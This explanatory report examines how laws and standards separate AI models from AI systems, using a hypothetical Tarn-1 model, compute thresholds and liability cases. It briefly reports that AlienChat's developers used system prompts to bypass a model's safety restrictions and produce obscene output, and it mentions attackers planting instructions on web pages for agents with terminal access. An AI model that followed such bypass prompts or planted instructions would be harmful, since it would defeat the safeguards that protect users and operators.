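| Environment | The mailbox | The loan process | The conversation and whatever follows from it |
| AI system? | Yes | No | Yes |

The Commission uses the spam filter as an example of supervised learning, which means learning from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. If the provider replaces the filter with a handwritten list of banned words, it is no longer an AI system, even if users see the same junk folder. The wide reading of paragraph 42 is awkward because it would exclude a filter based on logistic regression, even though that filter learns from labelled mail as the Commission describes.

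The lender could use the formula to refuse thousands of people unfairly, and the formula would still fall outside the Act's definition. If the lender replaces it with a trend line that the spreadsheet fits to past repayments, whether the definition covers it depends on the dispute over regression. If a cell sends each application to a language model and returns the model's output, the spreadsheet has an AI function, and the exclusion for ordinary spreadsheets no longer applies.

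The Tarn chat app passes the test. A chat window is not one of the seven elements, so on a literal reading the research endpoint seems to pass too, since it takes prompts and returns text over a network. The downloadable Tarn-1 file is harder to classify. On a disk it receives no input and produces no output, but it becomes part of a working system once someone loads it into software that can run it. The Commission's guidelines don't cover the difference between AI systems and general-purpose models, so they can't be used to determine the obligations of the file's publisher under the Act.

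## Checking whether the law sees a general-purpose or frontier model

The publisher of the Tarn-1 file can have duties under the EU AI Act even if the file is not an AI system, because the Act has separate rules for some models. Article 3(63) defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Article 3(66) defines a "general-purpose AI system" as one that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of another system. The Act does not define "AI model", so it does not settle where a model ends.

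### The model inside the system

Under Recital 97, an AI model is an essential component of an AI system but is not a system on its own. It becomes one when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Tarn-1 file is therefore a model. The research endpoint probably supplies a model too, although it seemed to meet all seven elements of an AI system. Recital 97 lists application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends requests to a model, among the ways to put a model on the market, along with downloads and physical copies. Including APIs would make little sense if an API were enough to turn every model into a system.

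Under recital 97, a company that puts its own model into its own system and markets the system has the duties for both the model and the system, so Tarn's developer could not avoid the model rules by offering Tarn-1 only through the chat app. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the main duties for models: technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. A free and open-source licence can remove the first two, unless the model is classified as having systemic risk.

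If another company builds the app, Tarn's developer is responsible for the model and the other company for the system. But the developer may supply Tarn-1 outside the EU and clearly rule out its use in the EU, and the other company may sell its app there anyway. In that case, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the app company should count as the model's provider. It might then have to document the model without having seen how it was trained.

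### The 10^23 FLOP criterion

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the July 2025 guidelines add an indicative criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The compute figure combines a model's size with the amount of training data. Recital 98 of the Act treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, a common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. A billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^23 FLOP. If Tarn-1 has 400 billion parameters and was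 trained on 33 trillion tokens, the same formula gives about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 800 times the 10^23 threshold.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold partly reflects a choice about whom to regulate, as models don't suddenly become general at that level of compute. The European Commission raised the figure after its public consultation because academic groups and non-profits had trained the smaller models among its examples only for research. It considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

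A model's capabilities override its training compute in deciding whether it is general-purpose. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model specifically to transcribe speech. The model meets the criterion because its output is text, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. The same goes for a model that reads text aloud and for one that generates songs from lyrics. A chess model with the same training compute does not meet the criterion, because it generates neither language nor images. The guidelines treat a model that increases the resolution of images as meeting the criterion because it generates images, which is inconsistent with the criterion's requirement that the images be made from text. The model is not general-purpose either way, because its task is narrow.

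The exception also applies below the threshold, so an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is a general-purpose model. As with AI systems, a model outside the legal category can still be dangerous, and separate duties may apply to the system around it.

### The 10^25 FLOP presumption

Some general-purpose models fall into a further class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the date the model exceeds this threshold, or the date the provider learns that it will. Because providers allocate compute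 in advance, the notice may be due before training is complete.

The European Commission counts compute differently for the two thresholds. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to changes in the weights. For the 10^25 threshold, it also counts most other compute that adds to the model's capabilities, such as compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for failed experiments and safety tests doesn't count.

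Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, creates a larger gap. The compute used to train the first model doesn't count towards the second, so a small model can stay below the threshold even if it learns from one far above it. Compute estimates may also be off by up to 30%, which creates some uncertainty near the threshold. A model that its provider reports at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25.

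A provider can try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for an exemption. As the most advanced models improve, a model that barely exceeds 10^25 FLOP should have a better case, even though the threshold in the Act stays the same until the Commission adjusts it.

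### What American laws call a model

American lawmakers have mostly used a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations. It appeared in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined models and systems separately. The order defined an AI model as a component of an information system that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs, and an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI. Its main category, the "dual-use foundation model", depended on dangerous capabilities as well as size. As an interim rule, companies had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

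California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept the larger number but dropped the distinction. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that varies in autonomy and can, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infer from the input it receives how to generate ..." that can affect physical or virtual environments. This is the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system with small changes. California added "engineered" and removed adaptiveness and the list of outputs. Another California law, reproduced on Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.1*, uses the same words to define "artificial intelligence" as a whole.

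SB 53 then defines two narrower terms. A "foundation model" is an artificial intelligence model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer.

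Read literally, the first definition covers the whole Tarn chat app, including its filters and system prompt. The rest of the law suggests a narrower meaning, because it refers to training compute and weights, which belong to a trained network. AGORA's text also refers to combining a frontier model "with other software", which implies that some software is outside the model. The narrower reading seems better, but the definitions don't expressly exclude the prompt or the filters.

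This ambiguity has little effect on which companies SB 53 covers, since that depends on training compute and, for the heavier duties, revenue. It has more effect on what they assess. A large developer has to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risks "from the frontier model". One developer might test Tarn-1 without filters and another might test the complete chat app, and both could say they had assessed the model, so a reader has to find out which configuration was tested. The ambiguity may last, because the yearly review of definitions that SB 53 requires from 2027 covers "frontier model" and the two kinds of developer, but not "artificial intelligence model".

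The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the state's RAISE Act to use California's definitions of all three kinds of model. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment also removed a test based on the cost of training and another for distilled models. A distilled model now has to exceed 10^26 operations itself to count as a frontier model, which leaves the same kind of gap as in the EU. Cooley also points out that later training can take a model over the threshold even if the original run did not. If Tarn-1's developer adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to the original 8 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

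Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act has the same 10^26 threshold but doesn't define "artificial intelligence model". For "artificial intelligence" it relies on an earlier statute, *815 ILCS 550/5*, which again describes a "machine-based system" in nearly the OECD's words. California's wording could be fixed with a small change like the one in a separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which defines an artificial intelligence model as a "component of a system".

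Executive Order 14409, a federal order of June 2026, uses capability rather than compute to identify frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order calls for classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide whether an AI system is a "covered frontier model", a term that officials had until 1 August 2026 to define. A capability test could catch a model like o1-mini, which a compute threshold would miss, but no one knows whether a model is covered until someone runs the test. The order also asks developers to share certain new models with the government, which McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes as voluntary.

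### One chat service under each law

Suppose the Tarn chat app is available in the EU, California, New York and Illinois and has 3 million monthly users. Its developer trained Tarn-1 with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total and had $2 billion in revenue last year. Without the reinforcement learning, the three state frontier laws would not cover Tarn-1, but the EU's presumption of high-impact capabilities would still apply.

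| Law | Model: Tarn-1 | System: the chat app | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes, with a presumption of high-impact capabilities | Only through the model inside it | Yes, as provider of the model |
| EU AI Act, rules for AI systems | Not on its own | Yes, as a general-purpose AI system; the duties depend on its use | Yes, as provider of the system |
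| California SB 53 | Yes, as a frontier model | Unclear, because the definition of "model" describes a system | Yes, as a large frontier developer |
| California section 22757.1 | Not on its own | Yes, as a generative AI system with over 1,000,000 monthly users | Yes, as the company that produces the system |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, as a frontier model | Unclear, for the same reason as in California | Yes, as a large frontier developer |
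| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, as a frontier model | Unclear, because "artificial intelligence model" has no definition | Yes, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | It would have been above the interim reporting threshold | Only through the model inside it | It would have had to report to the government |
| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on cyber capabilities | Possibly, since the tests are of an "AI system" | Sharing new models is voluntary |

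## Using the terms of ISO/IEC and NIST documents

Companies often describe their AI risk work in the terms of voluntary standards, because auditors and large customers ask for them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together in a committee called SC 42. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes guidance on the same subjects. These documents cover different units, and a buyer who thinks a standard for companies is one for models may rely on a model that nobody has tested for the buyer's purpose.

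### ISO's "system" and "model"

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually called 22989, is free to read and supplies vocabulary for other AI standards. It defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. This definition fits the Tarn chat app well, since engineers put its weights, prompt, filters and interface together for a purpose.

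The definition of "model" causes more trouble. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon ...". Sun and colleagues note that ISO already had this general definition in other standards, which may explain why it is broad enough to include an architect's cardboard model of a house.

A representation has to represent something, as a weather model represents the atmosphere, and forecasters can measure that model's errors. A language model is also a representation after pre-training, the first stage of training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next token of real text as probable as possible. The usual measure of error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. That average is lowest when the network's probabilities match those of the text,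 so a pre-trained network represents its training text more or less accurately.

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns this network into an assistant, has a different objective. In one common method, the developer scores replies and maximises the average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained network. At the optimum, each reply has a probability proportional to p × exp(r/β), where p is its old probability, r is its score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pre-trained network answers a request for ransomware 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time. If a refusal scores 5β more than an answer, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and the fine-tuned network refuses 99% of the time.

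That 99% reflects what the developer rewarded and doesn't estimate how often people refuse such requests in any body of text. Sun and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned GPT-3, if it is a model of anything, is an imprecise model of the perfect AI assistant. No such assistant exists, so nobody can measure the error as a forecaster would.

The same standard has a better term, "machine learning model", which it defines as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from input data. This definition fits Tarn-1 without requiring it to represent anything. The standard's example is a line fitted by linear regression, so the term also covers software that the wide reading of the European Commission's guidelines would exclude from the AI Act.

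### The draft amendment on generative AI

ISO published ISO/IEC 22989 four months before ChatGPT appeared. SC 42 has since drafted an amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025). National standards bodies finished voting on the draft in November 2025, but in June 2026 ISO still listed it at the close of the voting stage. A second amendment was at an earlier stage. Until ISO publishes the generative AI amendment, its wording may change, and citing it as an international standard would be premature.

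The draft defines an "AI model" as a model used in an AI system. This relies on the existing definition of "model", so the problem with "representation" remains. It also makes the term depend on use, so on a literal reading the Tarn-1 file would become an AI model only when someone put it into a system, which the drafters probably did not intend. A "foundation model" is an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. This is close to the EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model, but without a compute criterion.

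The draft defines a large language model as one that "encodes the functioning of natural language" and helps with language tasks. This definition, too, describes pre-training better than it does a trained habit of refusing. The draft's other terms are easier to apply. For instance, it treats a prompt as an input to a generative AI system and calls a system that also retrieves existing data a "retrieval-augmented generation system".

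### What each ISO standard is about

The numbers 42001, 23894 and 42005 often appear together in company documents, although they do different jobs. The table gives their status in mid-2026.

| Standard | Unit | Purpose | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42001 | An organisation's management system | Requirements that an auditor can certify | Published |
| 23894 | An organisation's risk management | Guidance | Published |
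| 42005 | An AI system and the people it affects | Guidance on impact assessment | Published |
| 42006 | A certification body | Requirements for those who audit management systems | Published |
| 42007 | Assessment schemes for AI systems | Guidance for people who design such schemes | Draft |
| 42119-2 | An AI system and its components | Requirements and guidance on testing | Published |
| 42119-3 | An AI system, including its non-AI parts | Guidance on verification and validation | Close to publication |
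| 42119-7 | AI under test by red teams | Red teaming | Early draft |
| 42119-8 | A system that turns text prompts into text | Quality assessment, including safety | Early draft |

The guidance in 23894 builds on ISO's general standard for risk management, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so the organisation starts from its own goals. An impact assessment under 42005 focuses more on people outside the organisation. If two hospitals used the Tarn chat app, one to draft discharge letters and the other to answer patients' questions, they would need to consider different patients and different errors, even though they bought the same product.

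The 42119 series deals most directly with testing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI systems, using the risks to choose suitable tests. A tester could use it on Tarn-1 as a component, but the result would cover only that component. Part 3 covers the interaction between AI and non-AI components, where a fault can arise even if each component works alone. For example, Tarn-1 might write a correct dose in milligrams that the hospital's software reads as micrograms.

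Singapore proposed ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* as a common approach to benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Part 8 covers only text-to-text systems, so it may be of little use for the Tarn coding agent, whose commands can delete files.

BSI's *ART/1*, the page of the British committee on AI standards, could mislead a buyer because it lists the UK edition of 42001 as withdrawn in March 2026 and that of 23894 as withdrawn in June 2024. ISO still lists both international standards as published. European editions of the same texts have probably replaced the British ones, since national bodies must withdraw conflicting standards when they adopt a European one. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the European edition of 22989, includes that instruction in its foreword.

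### NIST's move from systems to models

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, describes an AI system as an "engineered or machine-based system" that can, for a given set of objectives, generate outputs that influence real or virtual environments. Sun and colleagues report that NIST adapted this from the OECD's 2019 Recommendation and ISO/IEC 22989. The wording seems to combine ISO's "engineered" with the OECD's "machine-based". California's SB 53 also uses "engineered or machine-based system", but to define an "artificial intelligence model", so a company can describe the same chat app as a system under NIST's framework and as a model under state law.

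The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and suits a system in a known setting. In "map", one of its four functions, an organisation establishes the intended purpose, the users and the context before it measures anything. A bank can do this for its loan software, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't do it for every company that will build on the model.

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, partly adjusts the framework to such models. It generally uses "generative AI" to mean generative foundation models, but it places risks at the level of the model or system, the application, and the wider ecosystem. These distinctions are useful for assessing confabulation, for example, where a model confidently produces false statements. A tester can measure how often Tarn-1 invents a drug interaction, but the harm depends on whether a pharmacist checks the answer.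 If every pharmacy in a country relied on Tarn-1, the mistake would also be a common mode failure.

Of these documents, the draft AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, focuses most on the model. NIST released it in July 2024 and a second version in January 2025. It asks developers to anticipate misuse, protect the model from theft, measure the risk before deployment and respond to misuse afterwards. The category "dual-use foundation model" comes from Executive Order 14110, which asked NIST for such guidance. The focus on the model also has a practical reason, since anyone who steals or downloads the weights gets none of the filters, and only the developer can act before many other companies have built on the model. The order was revoked in the same month that the second draft appeared, so anyone who cites AI 800-1 should check whether NIST has finalised it and otherwise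 call it a draft.

In January 2026 NIST published another draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Although the draft is about models, any score comes from a running configuration, with a prompt and sampling settings that the evaluator chose. The same month NIST asked the public for information about securing AI agents, describing an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. For agents, NIST has therefore returned to the system as the unit of analysis. This makes sense because an attacker who plants instructions on a web page can do far more damage if the model reading the page also has a terminal.

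### A certificate read as evidence about a model

Suppose a hospital wants to use the Tarn chat app to answer patients' questions about medicines. The hospital asks for evidence that the model is safe, and its purchasing officer accepts the developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is genuine, but the auditor may have issued it without testing how Tarn-1 answers questions about medicines.

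A company seeking this certificate has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, consider impacts on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The auditor reads the company's documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. Those records may include a risk assessment of Tarn-1, but the auditor uses it only to check how the company carries out its process and doesn't certify the assessment's conclusion.

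The company also sets its own criteria for which risks it accepts. One developer might accept a dangerous error in 1 of every 100 answers about doses, and another might accept 1 in 100,000. Both could receive the certificate if they justified their criteria and followed them. If the first developer replaced Tarn-1 with a different model the day after the audit, the certificate would normally stay valid, subject to yearly checks, but evidence about Tarn-1 would not apply as readily to the new model.

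Khlaaf observed in 2023 that people often conflate risk assessment with risk management. A risk assessment is a method for identifying, evaluating and reporting the risks of a system. It is one component of risk management, a continuous process that helps an organisation identify and manage its risks. She used ISO/IEC 42001, then still a draft, as an example of a risk management framework. The confusion is understandable with 42001 because a certified company should have risk assessments, so the certificate can look like a summary of them.

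What the certificate supports is a claim about the company:

> In May 2026, an accredited auditor found that the Tarn developer's processes for managing AI risk, in the teams that build and run the chat app, met the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001:2023.

The words about teams matter because each certificate has a stated scope. A certificate that covers the app team but not the researchers who train the models is not evidence of how the developer handles training. Within its scope, a certificate is some evidence that the developer will record a reported fault and act on it. A hospital should value that in a supplier it may depend on for years.

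The hospital can also use it to decide what to ask for. The developer should have a risk assessment and an impact assessment for the app, along with a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it chose and explains why it left others out. The developer may decline to share these documents, but it can't easily claim they don't exist. The hospital would still need to test the chat app on questions like those its patients ask and have a pharmacist mark the answers. Certificates for AI systems themselves may become more common once ISO completes 42007, but buyers would still have to check which version and which uses a certificate covers.

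### European harmonised standards

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system or general-purpose AI model that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements which that standard covers. The presumption applies only after the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so being a "European standard" is not enough. The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard in June 2023 without changes, but it contains vocabulary and gives a provider no presumption of having met the Act's requirements.

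CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, are writing standards for the Act in a joint committee, JTC 21. They missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. The first draft reached public enquiry in October 2025: prEN 18286, on quality management systems. That month they also agreed on measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. A provider can comply with the Act without a harmonised standard, but must then show by other means that it meets each requirement.

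The existing ISO standards are a poor substitute, partly because they define risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which is much closer to Khlaaf's usage than to ISO's. A lender that followed ISO/IEC 23894 to manage the risk that bad loans pose to its profits would still have to assess the risk that its software unfairly refuses people who would have repaid.

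## Identifying the product when harm is disputed

A company chooses its standards and writes its risk assessments before anything has gone wrong. After an injury, a claimant, prosecutor or regulator chooses the unit of analysis, which may differ from the one the company assessed. The choice matters partly because makers of defective products usually face strict liability, which means they have to pay for the injuries their products cause even if they were careful. Someone who sues over a bad service normally has to prove carelessness. A chat app can have a name, a price and terms of use without being a "product" in this legal sense.

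### The app and the words in it

American product liability law developed around physical objects, such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, images and words as products, so a publisher is not strictly liable for bad advice in a book. Apps contain both working software and words, and courts disagree about whether social media platforms are products.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots that play fictional characters on the company's app, Character A.I. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). The company argued that the app was a service, but the judge held that it is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app rather than "ideas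 or expressions within the app". The alleged defects were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The complaint also objected to content, namely what the characters had said about sex and suicide, but the judge reasoned that the design defects had made those conversations possible.

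No test of a model's weights would reveal that an app lacks an age check, which is one reason a court may look at the app instead of the model. The human mannerisms are harder to classify. When a character writes "Uhm", that is part of its output, but the company can make such output more likely through training or the system prompt. If shaping output in this way counts as design, almost anything a chatbot writes might count too. The judge did not have to decide exactly where design ends and output begins, because at this stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

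The model became relevant in the claim against Google. In Florida, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, and that Google supplied the computing hardware the app needed. The judge found these allegations sufficient, although an allegation that the app merely used technology similar to Google's would not have been. The judge called Character A.I. a large language model in one passage of the order and an app in another. A trial would have had to resolve this inconsistency to identify Google's component.

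The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, so the ruling is a preliminary decision by one trial court. It left open whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, describes the court's treatment of that question as "only a cursory analysis". Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would avoid the dispute over services by classifying AI systems as products.

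### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), includes software in general in its definition of a product, whether people install it or use it over a network. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states had until the same date to write it into national law. Claimants sue under those national laws and generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, so anyone assessing a claim has to check whether the country concerned has written the directive into its law.

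The Directive's preamble also distinguishes software from information. The contents of an e-book are not a product, so a wrong dose in one falls outside the rules. The case is less clear when a chatbot gives the wrong dose. Its answer is information, but a claimant could argue that software which invents doses is not as safe as people are entitled to expect.

More than one company can be liable for the same injury. According to DataGuidance, "manufacturer" includes anyone who presents themselves as the maker by putting their name or trademark on a product. A hospital that offered the Tarn chat app under its own brand could therefore be liable as a manufacturer, even though it had not trained the model. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. Components can be intangible, so Tarn-1 would presumably count as one if another company built it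 into an app. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for that product.

The manufacturer remains responsible after launch for as long as it controls the software. Suppose the Tarn chat app tells users to confirm every dose with a pharmacist, and in March 2027 the developer rewrites the system prompt and accidentally removes that instruction. The weights haven't changed, but the developer can't escape liability by showing that the app was safe at launch. The same applies if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the app safe. After a large enough change, which the Directive calls a substantial modification, the product counts as newly placed on the market. DataGuidance notes that this can happen through an update or an AI system's continuous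 learning. An app launched in November 2026 is under the older rules, but a later substantial modification can bring it under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover discrimination or a breach of privacy alone, so the Directive would not help a borrower unfairly refused a loan by a lender's software.

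In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that limits product liability to AI in a physical form, according to Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026). If a care robot and a chat app gave the same dangerous advice, both could be products in the EU, but only the robot could be one in China, where a person harmed by the app would normally have to prove fault.

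### What a remedy leaves in place

To prevent further harm, and not only compensate for past harm, a court or regulator has to act on the unit that contains the cause, which is not always the unit named in the complaint.

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app built on a foreign large language model. In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted two people who developed and ran it of producing obscene material for profit. El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores de un* (2026) reports that police experts examined 12,495 chat excerpts from 150 paying users and classified 3,618, or 29%, as pornographic. According to Sun and colleagues, the defendants argued that the ability to produce such content was inherent in the model, but the court blamed the system, especially the developers' prompts that bypassed the model's restrictions. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判，開發者及營運者一審判囚4年及1年6個月*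 (2026), from a Hong Kong financial news site, adds that the court found the output highly controllable and predictable. The defence said the prompts were only meant to make the characters more lifelike.

The 29% figure describes the whole app, so it can't show which account is right. A better test would send the same user messages to the same model twice, once with AlienChat's prompts and once with a neutral prompt. If the share of obscene replies fell from 29% to 2% with the neutral prompt, AlienChat's prompts would be responsible for most of them, but a fall to only 25% would support the defence. According to a Beijing News report, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026), the appeal judges adjourned in January 2026 partly to consider whether experts should explain the technology. On 3 December 2026 they changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material, but kept the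 sentences of four years and 18 months. The change is surprising because the first court had accepted that private chats between a user and a chatbot were not dissemination in the typical sense.

AlienChat had shut down in April 2024, but neither the shutdown nor the convictions changed the foreign model, and any developer with access to it could write similar prompts. Another Chinese court sentenced six developers of a comparable service, launched in January 2025, to terms of just over three to just under four years. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a report in China's Legal Daily, quotes the judge as saying that a generative model with built-in safety filters is not itself a criminal tool, and that the defendants had "trained" it into one. The methods listed are rewriting system prompts, writing character descriptions and adding an image generator, none of which requires changing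 the language model's weights. Someone who took "trained" literally might look for a retrained model to delete and overlook the prompts.

When Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, it objected to the lack of age checks for children and to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI could add an age check to the product without changing the model, but removing a person's data from the model is much harder. An operator can delete a person's record from a retrieval database, and the system will no longer find it. Training on the same record slightly changes a very large number of weights, which millions of other records also change, so there is no separate entry to delete.

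OpenAI restored the service in April 2023 with new rights for users and non-users, but Sun and colleagues note that it did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in earlier training. The authority later fined OpenAI 15 million euros, but the fine did not change the model's weights either. OpenAI controlled both the model and the service. If one company had trained the model and another had run the chatbot, the second could have added notices and age checks but probably could not have retrained the model.

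Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, argued in its defence that its algorithm was neutral and distinct from its database. Its neural network turns each photo of a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that photos of the same person produce similar lists. When a customer uploads a photo, the service computes its embedding and searches for close matches in the database, which by 2024 covered more than 50 billion images scraped from the web. The network and the database are separable, and without a database the network can compare two faces but can't identify a stranger. But Clearview had also used scraped photos to train the network, so deleting the database would not remove everything the company had gained from them.

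A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union roughly followed the distinction Clearview had drawn between its algorithm and its database. The company, which admitted no liability, agreed not to give most private organisations in the United States access to the database, and to deny access to anyone in Illinois for five years. It could still sell the algorithm alone for buyers to use on their own photos. Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia regarded the embeddings as biometric data about identifiable people and acted against the service as a whole. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to privacy law, so better definitions of "model" and "system" might not have changed the outcome.

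| Dispute | Unit blamed | What the remedy reached | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlienChat | System, especially its prompts | The app and two people behind it | The foreign model, available to other developers |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Model, for its training data; product, for missing age checks | The service in Italy, then OpenAI through a fine | Weights trained on the disputed data |
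| Clearview, US settlement | System, mainly its database of faces | Access to the database | The algorithm, and database access for public bodies outside Illinois |
| Clearview, EU, Canada and Australia | System, from collecting photos to matching them | The service in those places | The service in most of the US |

The same problem would arise if a court ordered Tarn's developer to withdraw the chat app because Tarn-1 invents drug doses. The research endpoint, the coding agent and the free download would still use the same weights, and another company could build a medical app on the download. If the harm instead occurred because the prompt lacked an instruction to consult a pharmacist, the developer could correct the prompt within minutes, and replacing Tarn-1 with a new model might not help. After the case closes, a hospital should therefore ask which part the developer changed before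 relying on any other Tarn product.

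## Placing prompts, tools and filters inside or outside the model

Tarn's developer might tell the hospital it has "fixed the model" after retraining the weights, rewriting the system prompt or adding a filter. To tell these cases apart, people have to agree on where the model ends. Sun and colleagues propose a test for this, limited to present-day neural networks such as language models.

### Trained parameters and architecture

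The test comes from the OECD's 2024 memorandum, which describes a model as a core component that a system uses for inference (running a trained network on an input to get an output). The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, change while people build the model and usually stay fixed afterwards. Sun and colleagues drew three criteria from this description, then simplified them to two. A part belongs to a model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters.

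Sun and colleagues include the architecture as well as the trained parameters, because the weights can't run without it. An engineer could keep every weight, change one of the operations between the layers and get different outputs, so a file of weights doesn't fully identify a model.

When a service contains several sets of trained parameters, they count as one model if they work together to produce a single inference and can't produce it separately. The table applies the test and this counting rule to ten parts of a language model service.

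| Part | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Inside the model |
| User prompt | No, it comes from outside | No | Outside the model and the system |
| System prompt | Yes, if the operator stores it with the configuration | No | Outside the model, inside the system |
| Activations | No, they are passing results of a calculation | No | Outside the model |
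| Retrieval database | Yes, if it is built into the service | No | Outside the model, inside the system |
| Temperature setting | No, it is a setting | No | Outside the model, part of the system's configuration |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Yes | Yes | Inside the model whose weights it adjusts |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Yes | Yes | Inside the model, with all their experts |
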